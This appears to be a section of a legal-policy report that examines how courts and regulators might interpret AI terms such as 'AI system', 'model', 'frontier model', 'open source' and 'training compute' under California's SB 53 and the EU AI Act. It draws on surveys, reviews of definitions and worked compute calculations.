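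Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, proposes using embedding models instead of large language models, arguing that this method is easier to replicate. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. A researcher could also use this method to study specialist usage, by building one embedding model from machine-learning papers published before September 2025 and another from newspapers, then comparing which words are closest to "training" in each. The comparison might show that engineers and journalists use the word differently, but it probably wouldn't show whether engineers count an abandoned run as training.

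### Designing a test for "training compute"

Researchers could ask that question directly in a survey, using the kind of job list suggested earlier for expert witnesses. Engineers, lawyers and general readers would read the same sentence about training compute and mark which jobs count toward the total. Half of each group would see the sentence in a statute and the other half in a research paper, because Tobia and colleagues found that the legal setting affects how people understand a word. If engineers included more jobs when they read the statute, technical reports would be a less reliable guide to how they understand the law. The sample would need to include engineers at universities and public institutes, whose employers have less to lose from a broad answer.

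Suppose a well-designed survey found that 80 per cent of engineers left out the abandoned run and 70 per cent of general readers included it. A court would still have to decide whose understanding should count. Grove (2022) argues that some disputes about interpretive method depend largely on such normative questions, which more data can't answer.

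## Surveys and document reviews of how AI terms are defined

Before a court can follow specialists' usage of a term, it needs to know that they use the term in the same way. Researchers have looked for shared usage by surveying AI specialists and collecting definitions from papers, laws and technical standards. They have mostly studied broad terms such as "AI" and "model" rather than narrower ones such as "training compute", and the agreement they found varies a good deal from term to term.

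### "AI": more agreement on examples than on definitions

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 survey that asked 98 AI researchers, recruited through mailing lists, whether each of six technologies was based on AI. Of the researchers, 93 per cent agreed at least somewhat that Apple's assistant Siri was, 80 per cent that automated licence-plate readers were, and 74 per cent that software for comparing police booking photos was. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them most, at 60 per cent. Only 11 per cent agreed that an infrared camera was based on AI, and nobody agreed that binoculars were. The survey took place more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, so its results describe an older field.

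When Krafft and colleagues then invited the same people to define AI, only 18 did so. Two coders sorted the answers using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The scheme classifies definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they measure the machine against humans or against an ideal of rationality. Working separately, the coders agreed on only 56 per cent of the definitions. After settling their differences, they classified 72 per cent as measuring the machine against the ideal. In a second survey, 65 per cent of 86 researchers preferred a ready-made definition of that kind.

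A judge deciding whether a licence-plate reader is AI would learn much more from the ratings than from the definitions. For most of the six technologies, people who would define AI differently still agreed on whether the technology was AI. The ratings also show that specialists don't always use a term more narrowly than other people do. Earlier research in Seattle found that city employees did not consider licence-plate readers AI, so the researchers' usage would have brought more technology under a local AI rule than the employees' usage did.

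Krafft and colleagues compared the researchers with 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57 per cent compared machines with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62 per cent of the documents' definitions and in 28 per cent (five out of 18) of the researchers'. Some of the documents came from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't fully separate practitioners from outsiders. Part of the gap may reflect how people describe AI when they write for the public.

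Legal definitions have multiplied since then. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel collected 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that 32 of them did not define AI. These include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and some binding laws. No element appeared in all of the other 68 definitions. The most common, autonomy or decision-making, appeared in 54, while learning or adapting appeared in 46, producing outputs in 42 and imitating humans in 36.

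Weitzel estimates that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a sundial or a cheap calculator. No court is likely to regulate sundials, but to exclude them a judge would have to rely on some idea of AI that the text leaves out. Specialist usage could supply that idea even where a statutory definition exists. The study is limited because Weitzel gathered the texts from news reports, tracking services and law-firm alerts, and coded them alone.

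Weitzel is also sceptical of researchers' definitions, because many depend on a machine doing something "complex", and people stop calling a task complex once a machine can do it. In 1958 the computer scientist Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess program would get to the core of human intellect. After losing to one in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov called it "as intelligent as an alarm clock". If legal usage changed in the same way, each technology would escape regulation as it became routine. The 2019 ratings give some reason to doubt that this would happen, because four-fifths of the researchers classed licence-plate readers as AI even though they were not new by then.

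### Where a model ends and a system begins

The EU AI Act gives different duties to providers of AI models and providers of AI systems. Engineers make a similar distinction when they call GPT-4 a model and ChatGPT a product built around one. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) investigated how far written definitions support this distinction.

The review searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After removing duplicates and papers on particular applications, it screened 896 papers and kept 37. It also included a manual search of more than 80 official, technical and policy documents, including Chinese ones. The two searches found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related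 terms, with some definitions counted twice because both searches found them.

Engineers use "AI model" constantly and seldom need to explain it to one another, so the lower number for it does not mean that the term is rarer or less settled. Sun and colleagues describe a 2023 review that covered 101 definitions of 69 AI terms, none of them for "AI model" or "AI system".

The definitions that do exist use "model" in two main senses. In the older sense, a model represents something else, as a weather model represents the atmosphere. In the newer sense, it is the component that does a system's reasoning, whether or not it represents anything. Sun and colleagues argue that companies building the most capable models now use the word almost entirely in the newer sense. They point out that fine-tuning a language model to be polite makes it a less accurate representation of the text it learned from,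 yet nobody thinks it has become less of a model. This is a good argument about usage, but they did not ask any developers how they use the word.

The older sense is still used in law. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, described AI models as mathematical representations of patterns in the personal data used to train them. A privacy regulator has a reason to prefer that description, since it makes a model look more like something privacy law should cover.

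Sun and colleagues propose a working boundary between models and systems for today's neural networks. The model consists of the trained parameters, including the weights, and their architecture. The system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and whatever connects them. A system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user types a question) and a database that the model consults therefore belong only to the system.

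A Chinese court made a similar distinction in the AlienChat case. It convicted a chatbot app's developers of producing obscene material and faulted them rather than the underlying model, because it found that the app's own components had brought out the behaviour.

The boundary could decide a dispute under SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Suppose a developer leaves the weights alone but gives the model new instructions and a database of chemistry papers, which make it much better at planning how to make dangerous compounds. Under Sun and colleagues' boundary, the developer has modified the system but not the model, so it does not have to publish a new report.

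The statute's wording makes that answer less certain. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is very close to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI *system*. The Attorney General could argue that California has merged the two terms and that the new database is therefore part of the model. The developer could reply that SB 53 also defines a "model weight" as a number in the model that training adjusts, which better fits the engineers' sense of "model".

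The developer's reply seems convincing for the compute threshold, because user interfaces aren't trained. It is weaker for the transparency report, which is supposed to tell the public about the risks of what a company releases. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues think in *Lineage Entries* that the law may not cover safety filters, tools and other parts of a product that surround the model. California's legislators could have avoided the problem with wording they already had. According to a California Assembly analysis, a draft of the vetoed SB 1047 defined "post-training modification" as modifying a model's capabilities "by any means".

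### Definitions that specialists borrow from governments

Most of the official definitions that Sun and colleagues found derive from a few sources. The OECD adapted its 2019 description of an AI system from Russell and Norvig's textbook, and standards bodies and the EU then drew on the OECD. In 2024 the OECD said it had revised its definition partly to help align it with the EU's work. EU legislators had meanwhile been moving the AI Act's wording closer to the OECD's.

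Some specialists now draw on definitions written for policy. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 definition to policymakers, and Sun and colleagues based their own definitions largely on the 2024 version. An expert witness who gave the OECD's definition of "AI system" in court might therefore be repeating wording that governments had negotiated with the AI Act in mind, rather than providing independent evidence that the Act follows technical usage.

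Tracing the chain of definitions back to a textbook doesn't settle what "model" means, because the meaning changed along the way. In Russell and Norvig's account, a model is a machine's representation of how the world works, which might let it predict that food is going off inside a closed fridge. Another part of the machine decides what to do. In 2022 the OECD used "AI model" to cover both the representation and the part that decides. Sun and colleagues identify five different descriptions of a model in the OECD's 2024 document, where the OECD acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist".

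In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for policymakers, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) trace nearly all legal definitions of AI to four families. Through interviews with legislative staff and drafters, they found that legislators often copy whole definitions from one another, even for laws with very different aims, without recognizing the assumptions behind them in their original setting.

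This copying limits what a count of definitions can prove. Ten laws that repeat the OECD's wording show the OECD's influence, but they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence about what engineers mean. A count is better at showing that a word has more than one sense, since one clear example of each is enough. It can also show when a definition changed, as the OECD's successive versions do for "model". Close agreement among writers who had not read one another would be good evidence of settled usage, but anyone claiming such agreement would have to trace each definition's source.

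Counts also leave out most of what practitioners write. A search for papers that discuss definitions will miss a technical report that uses "model" on every page without defining it, even though this kind of everyday use persuaded the judges in the tea and Corning cases. A researcher could learn whether engineers treat a system prompt as part of a model by checking what they include when they report a model's size or release its weights.

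### "Frontier model": a moving group and a fixed line

Practitioners usually use "frontier model" to mean one of the most capable models of the day, so any list of them soon goes out of date. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, named seven in May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, xAI's Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. The memo gives no compute figures for them, and the list seems to include the best model from each leading developer, whatever its training compute.

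A fixed compute threshold covers a different group of models, and the difference will grow. Sexton cites Epoch AI projections that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, and hardly anyone would call all of those frontier models in the relative sense. The threshold can also exclude models that engineers will call frontier models, such as one that matches the best models with only 8 × 10^25 operations because its developer found a more efficient method. That model would fall below California's threshold.

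People who work on the laws also use the same terms in different senses. An analysis of SB 53 prepared for the California Legislature described "foundation" or "frontier" models as the largest and most powerful AI systems "being built today". In the enacted text, frontier models are a small subset of foundation models and need not be among the best of their day.

The main legal definitions differ as follows:

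| Text | Term defined | What brings a model within it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, main definition (2023) | Dual-use foundation model | Broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, wide applicability, and high performance (or easy modification to reach it) at tasks posing a serious security risk |
| Executive Order 14110, temporary definition | The same | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data |
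| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or enough to expect performance like that of a 2024 model above that line |
| SB 1047, final version | Covered model | At first, more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
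| EU AI Act, Articles 3 and 51 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision that the model is equivalent |

The three state laws share a row because New York and Illinois closely follow California's wording. Their agreement is evidence of a common legislative policy but not of how engineers use the terms.

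The scope of SB 1047 depended heavily on whether its tests were joined by "or" or "and". The May 2024 version covered models that met either a compute threshold or a performance test, so it included efficient models below the compute threshold. The final version dropped the performance test and required a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. *Legal Considerations* explains that this would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper. The difference between the versions would have remained even if engineers had agreed on the meaning of every technical word in both.

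### The words that stay open

SB 53's compute threshold applies only to foundation models. Researchers at Stanford University coined that term in 2021 for models "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They were naming a trend, so they did not need to define exactly what counted as broad data. Executive Order 14110 repeated the phrase, and SB 53 uses "a broad data set". Lenhart and colleagues expect disputes over these words because the law leaves them under-defined.

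Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on protein and DNA sequences. The company could say that its data set, though enormous, isn't broad because it contains one kind of information. A biologist might answer that sequences from every branch of life are as broad as biological data can be. The executive order's temporary definition had a separate threshold for such models, but SB 53 has none, so whether the law applies could depend on the word "broad" even when the compute count is not in dispute. Practitioners' usage is little help here, since "broad data set" normally refers to text and images from across the web and nobody has needed to set its lower limit.

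California also changed the Stanford wording in ways that could matter. The Stanford definition covers models that *can* be adapted to many tasks, while SB 53 also requires that a model be "designed for generality of output", which may make evidence of the developer's intentions relevant. A company could argue that it designed a model only to write software and didn't expect it to be useful for much else. SB 53 also refers to "distinctive" tasks, where the AI Act refers to "distinct" ones. "Distinctive" ordinarily means unusual, but a court would probably read it as "different", because the ordinary meaning makes little sense here.

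Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't use the term "broad data", and it mentions training on a large amount of data only as an example. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough test based on whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. They treat models that only transcribe speech or generate music as too narrow, even above that figure. But as Lenhart and colleagues point out, the guidelines don't explain "competently", so a developer whose model does many things badly can't be sure whether the definition covers it.

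Some texts handle open-ended terms by referring to what specialists do. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have compared models using "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading foundation models. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Lawyers could have established which benchmarks were common by reading the results that developers published. Relying on practice in this way is sounder than asking engineers what a word means, because engineers leave a public record of the tests they run.

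The bill's benchmark comparison would still have caused difficulties. The bill didn't say whether the benchmarks had to be common in 2024 or at the time of the comparison. One of the most common in 2024 was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which the best models already scored around 90 per cent. A later and much weaker model could reach the same score after training aimed at such exams, and its developer might then have duties meant for the most capable models. There was also no model released in 2024 that could have served as the standard, because Grok 3 was the first trained with more than 10^26 operations.

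Article 51 of the AI Act refers to practice more loosely, calling for evaluation by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The word "appropriate" lets the Commission reject a common benchmark that no longer separates strong models from weak ones, but it also gives developers less warning of which tests will count.

Under SB 53, practitioners' usage can shape definitions through a yearly review. The California Department of Technology must consult academics, industry and others, then recommend definitions that reflect "scientific literature" and widely accepted standards. These must also align with any definition in federal law or regulation, so far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If a federal agency took its definition from California, the department could end up citing its own state's wording as outside support.

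### "Open source" and the people with a stake in it

An established specialist body and a large developer disagree over what "open source" means. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the definition of open-source software that most programmers accept. In October 2024 it published a definition for AI. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must also release the model's parameters and the code used to train and run it, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release all the data.

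Meta has called its Llama models open source since 2023. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights, but the licence prohibits some uses, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out must ask Meta for separate permission. Meta has not released the training data or described it in the detail the Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires. The OSI says Llama is not open source, while Meta has replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists. Other developers have been more careful with the label. Google calls its Gemma models "open", and OpenAI called the gpt-oss models it released in 2025 "open-weight".

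The "open source" label has had regulatory value in Europe since the AI Act became law. Providers of free and open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers must keep for regulators and supply to companies building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and Lenhart and colleagues note that the Act treats these alike whether they are open or proprietary. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the exemption would matter mainly for Meta's smaller models.

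To qualify for the Act's exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A developer that meets these conditions but keeps its training code and data secret can have the exemption, though its model would fail the OSI's definition. A licence like Llama's probably doesn't qualify, because under the Commission's guidelines a licence fails if it restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users.

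Both sides have a stake in how "open source" is defined. Meta benefits from the goodwill attached to the term and could save on compliance for some models. The OSI has no model to sell, but much of its authority depends on others accepting its definitions, and it relies partly on sponsorship from technology companies. Even within its own field, some long-standing advocates of free software objected that its AI definition was too lenient, because a developer can satisfy it without releasing all the training data.

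A court would do better to consider restrictive licences and training data separately than to choose a side. Practitioners have a settled usage on restrictive licences that is much older than the AI Act. The OSI's 1998 definition of open-source software ruled out discrimination against groups of users or fields of work, and programmers had applied it for decades before Meta released Llama. Practitioners have no settled usage on training data, but the Act's text resolves that point for the exemption because its list of what a developer must publish does not include the data.

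## How laws and developers count training compute

A threshold of 10^26 operations needs interpretation, even though it looks easier to apply than a word like "broad" or "open". Engineers agree on most of the arithmetic, but not on which operations to include. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that no standard method works across different model designs and ways of training.

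### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model's design. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, this gives:

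training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A dense model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which SB 53 expressly counts, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the threshold.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. For a model with 2 × 10^12 parameters, of which 2 × 10^11 are active, trained on the same 3 × 10^13 tokens, the correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Someone who entered all the parameters would get 3.6 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that SB 53 applied. A reader of the European Commission's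 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) could easily make this mistake, because the formula there uses the "total number of model parameters". The Commission limits the formula to dense models, but a reader has to know what "dense" means to notice the limit.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

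Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips for 87 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak and averages 40 per cent of that speed. The total is again about 9 × 10^25 operations.

"Utilisation" has two technical senses, and here they lead to opposite legal results. Erben and colleagues use it for the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically between 20 and 60 per cent in language-model training. Data-centre monitoring software often uses the same word for the share of time in which a chip is active. Putting a 95 per cent reading from such software into the formula would give 2.1 × 10^26 for the same run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute describes a hardware method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed, with no utilisation term. That would give almost 2.3 × 10^26, which is useful as an upper limit but a poor estimate.

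Specialists also disagree about which method is better. The Frontier Model Forum considers the design formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it works for any training technique and doesn't require a company to reveal its model's design. They compared the methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

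The proposed remedy is to average the two estimates, but the main text uses the geometric mean and an annex uses the harmonic mean. For a model with estimates of 8.5 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean is just above 10^26 and the harmonic mean is just below it. Few models will fall in so small a gap, but the example shows how detailed a legal rule would have to be for arithmetic alone to decide a case.

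The European Commission lets providers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith has followed the guidelines even if the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. SB 53 has no margin of error, so a California court would have to decide how to treat a careful estimate that turned out to be too low.

### Which operations belong in the total

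The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings within one set of guidelines. Its general rule, which it applies only to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, is that providers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. It based this rule on Recital 111 of the AI Act, which refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". For the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps to identify general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the computing that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

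The main positions are:

| Operations in question | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission, for systemic risk | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | No rule |
| Arithmetic repeated to save memory | Exclude | No position | Exclude | No rule |
| Generating synthetic data | No position | Exclude if other models could reuse the data | Include unless the data is public | No rule |
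| Reinforcement learning | No position | Include | Include | Include |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | No position | Include | Include | Include |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No position | Exclude | Exclude | No rule |
| Training models that the developer later merges | Include if it trains them further together | Include, counting a shared base once | Include | No express rule |
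| Low-precision arithmetic | Count equally | Count equally | Count equally | No distinction |

The Commission's rules date from 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, but this is more likely a mistake than evidence of a revision.

### Abandoned runs and repeated arithmetic

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out compute spent on discarded versions of a model because developers don't carry information from them directly into the final one. The European Commission also excludes compute that improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans". Under either rule, a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on its released model and 3 × 10^25 on abandoned runs would report 8 × 10^25.

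This agreement is useful evidence for reading SB 53, although the sources aren't fully independent. Erben and colleagues built on the Forum's brief, and the Commission took advice from the expert pool that produced their study. The Forum's members also benefit from a low count. But the Commission had no obvious reason to want a low count, and both it and the Forum had published their rules before California's governor approved SB 53. A court would have good grounds for reading "trained using" to exclude abandoned runs.

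A developer can leave out the compute from a failed run only if it actually abandoned that run. If it starts the released model from weights saved during the run, the European Commission counts the compute used to produce those weights. A court applying SB 53 should probably do the same, because that compute helped to set the released model's weights.

Repeated arithmetic gets less attention but can matter just as much. Developers often save chip memory during training by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Repeating the whole forward calculation would add two operations per parameter for each token, so the formula's 6 would become 8, and the dense model's 9 × 10^25 operations would become 1.2 × 10^26.

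The chips perform these operations, so a general reader would probably include them in the computing power "used". The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission exclude them because the operations save memory without making the model more capable. The exclusion also suits SB 53's purpose, since without it two developers could train identical models and have different duties just because one had chips with less memory.

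EU practice also departs from the AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation, because the Commission's design formula leaves out the assignments that the definition includes.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare such data to text written by people, since many developers can use it and it doesn't depend on the particular model being trained. They also point out that a developer may not know which model wrote the data or how much compute that took. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 expressly lists synthetic data generation. The Commission followed the recital rather than the convention its experts had proposed.

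Under the European Commission's rule, a developer has to count the operations used to generate synthetic data, including data it rejects. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer counts the operations used to write all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 10^12 parameters uses 2 × 10^25 operations to write 10^13 tokens of practice problems. Suppose the developer keeps a tenth of those tokens and the training run itself takes 9 × 10^25 operations. Counting only the operations used to generate the tokens it kept gives a total of 9.2 × 10^25, but the rule requires counting them all, which gives 1.1 × 10^26.

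The Commission doesn't count compute used to generate publicly accessible data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its practice problems, although competitors could then train on them. SB 53 has no rule on synthetic data, and a court could not fill that gap by looking to practitioners' usage, because practitioners disagree. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* treats the frequent omission of synthetic data from compute totals as a weakness in current regulation.

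All the texts that address reinforcement learning count it as training compute, but it involves more than one kind of computing. The model first generates attempts at a task, and the developer then uses some or all of them to update the weights. Suppose the dense model generates 1.4 × 10^13 tokens of attempts and learns from 2 × 10^12 of them. Generating the attempts takes 1.4 × 10^25 operations and the updates take 6 × 10^24, for the total of 2 × 10^25 in the first example. A developer that left out the compute for generating attempts would report 9.6 × 10^25 operations for the whole training run, which is below California's threshold.

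SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally also covers the model's attempts, since it can't learn without them. Erben and colleagues would similarly count both search and training for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. They include the search because the moves depended on the model's state at that point in training. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took 10^11.

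Another of their proposals, meant to reduce paperwork, would undo this result in some cases. It would let developers leave techniques out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The reinforcement learning in the example is 18 per cent of 1.1 × 10^26, so a developer could leave it out and report 9 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations only up to 5 per cent. SB 53 does not allow a 20 per cent exclusion to omit reinforcement learning, because the law names it.

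Developers often use a separate reward model to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The European Commission doesn't count the computing used to train the reward model. SB 53 doesn't mention reward models, and a court could plausibly treat training one as part of the "computing for" reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the extra operations count toward the total. When another company fine-tunes the model, that company may become responsible for it. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original that took 9 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 3 × 10^25.

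If the modifying company can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute, and the model already counts as one with systemic risk, the Commission uses a substitute threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations on its modification would therefore meet the test only if it didn't know the original figure. For other general-purpose models, the substitute is a third of 10^23.

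The amount of compute used to modify a model is also a weak guide to the effects. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports fine-tuning that materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more compute. The Commission is ultimately concerned with whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a company that used less than a third of the original compute may still have to assess whether it did.

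SB 53 adds the computing power used for the original training run to that used for a developer's changes to "a preceding foundation model", with no one-third rule. A lightly modified version of a frontier model is therefore probably also a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, which suggests that only the developer's own computing counts. A small firm that spends 10^22 operations adapting a released model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, even if the released model took well over 10^26 operations to train.

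### Distilled and merged models

A distilled model learns by imitating a larger one, often called the teacher, and can become much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. The European Commission nevertheless excludes the computing that trained the teacher. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations the teacher uses to produce its answers.

DLA Piper understood the Commission's guidelines differently, advising that developers of distilled models must take the original model's operations into account. Suppose a developer distils a model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train into one that takes 8 × 10^22. Under the Commission's rule, the smaller model is below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, but on DLA Piper's reading it is at about fifty times the threshold.

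The mistake is understandable, because elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. But the specific exclusion in the annex should prevail over that general passage. DLA Piper's advice fits the Commission's approach better for quantised versions, which store the same weights with fewer digits.

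SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. A state lawyer could argue that training the larger teacher model was part of the computing "used" to train the smaller one, but a model with newly trained weights isn't obviously a modification of its teacher. The argument would be even harder in New York, where legislators removed explicit coverage of distilled models when they adopted California's definition.

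Developers also combine models by averaging their weights or joining them as parts of a larger one. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined weights. If a developer joins ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train, the total is 10^26. If the ten models become parts of a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component's compute, 10^25, because joining models doesn't add up their capabilities. They concede that developers could exploit this rule to hide operations.

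Merging models that share an ancestor can lead to double counting. Suppose two models start from the same base, which took 7 × 10^25 operations to train, and each receives 10^25 more. Adding their totals gives 1.6 × 10^26, but the chips performed only 9 × 10^25 operations because they trained the base once. Erben and colleagues count the base once, and SB 53 should be read the same way because it refers to the computing power that a developer used.

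The Frontier Model Forum counts separately trained models as one model if the developer joins them and trains the result further. A chatbot and a separate safety filter remain two models even if every customer uses them together.

### Number precision and the supercomputer controls

Computers can store numbers with more or fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 16 makes each number less precise but lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission count every operation equally regardless of precision, and SB 53 makes no distinction either, so the law follows practice here. However, SB 53 includes integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones.

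The convention may be hard to apply to extreme reductions in precision. Erben and colleagues discuss a design that mostly replaces multiplication with simple addition, and suggest changing the 6 in the standard formula to as little as 0.16. For the dense model, that would reduce the total from 9 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^24. But they derived the new figure from energy use rather than a count of operations. A court applying either law should reject it, because an addition is an operation however little electricity it uses.

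US export law has dealt with similar problems for decades. In the early 1990s the government began to rate supercomputers by "composite theoretical performance", an estimate of their top speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a licence to send a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to military users in countries such as China and Russia, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users there. Ordinary computers soon reached these speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer with pictures of tanks, because it was fast enough to fall under the controls. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

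Raising the limit couldn't fix the measure, because the formula rated machines individually and buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that did a supercomputer's work. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that controlling individual machines was ineffective. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure based on high-precision floating-point speed. That measure also became a poor guide to AI chips, which get most of their speed from low-precision arithmetic.

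In October 2022 the department introduced controls on AI chips based on both their speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower data exchange. A year later the department dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. A 16-bit operation therefore counts twice as much as an 8-bit one under the export rules, but the same under SB 53. Both choices are sensible, because the export rule rates a chip that can work at either precision, while SB 53 uses the number of operations as a rough guide to a model's abilities.

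Counting training operations avoids the problem with clusters, because spreading a training run over more machines doesn't change the total. A fixed number can still become outdated.

### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, in a count that seems to date from mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected between 103 and 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. For the 10^26 threshold, Epoch AI projected around 30 models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

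These figures are uncertain. Many companies don't disclose enough for outsiders to apply either formula, so Epoch AI estimates some totals from benchmark scores. Such estimates can help a regulator find models to investigate, but because they are derived from the scores, they can't show that more computing produced higher ones. Epoch AI also warns that its projections will miss more models as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because fewer of the models above it will be notable. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would pass 10^25 by dates in 2025 and 2026, and their ranges together ran from 25 to 2,007.

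The count also depends on when two versions are treated as separate models. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. The European Commission treats later versions by the same provider as the same model if they come from the same large pre-training run. A company could therefore release five products in a year and add only one model to the official total.

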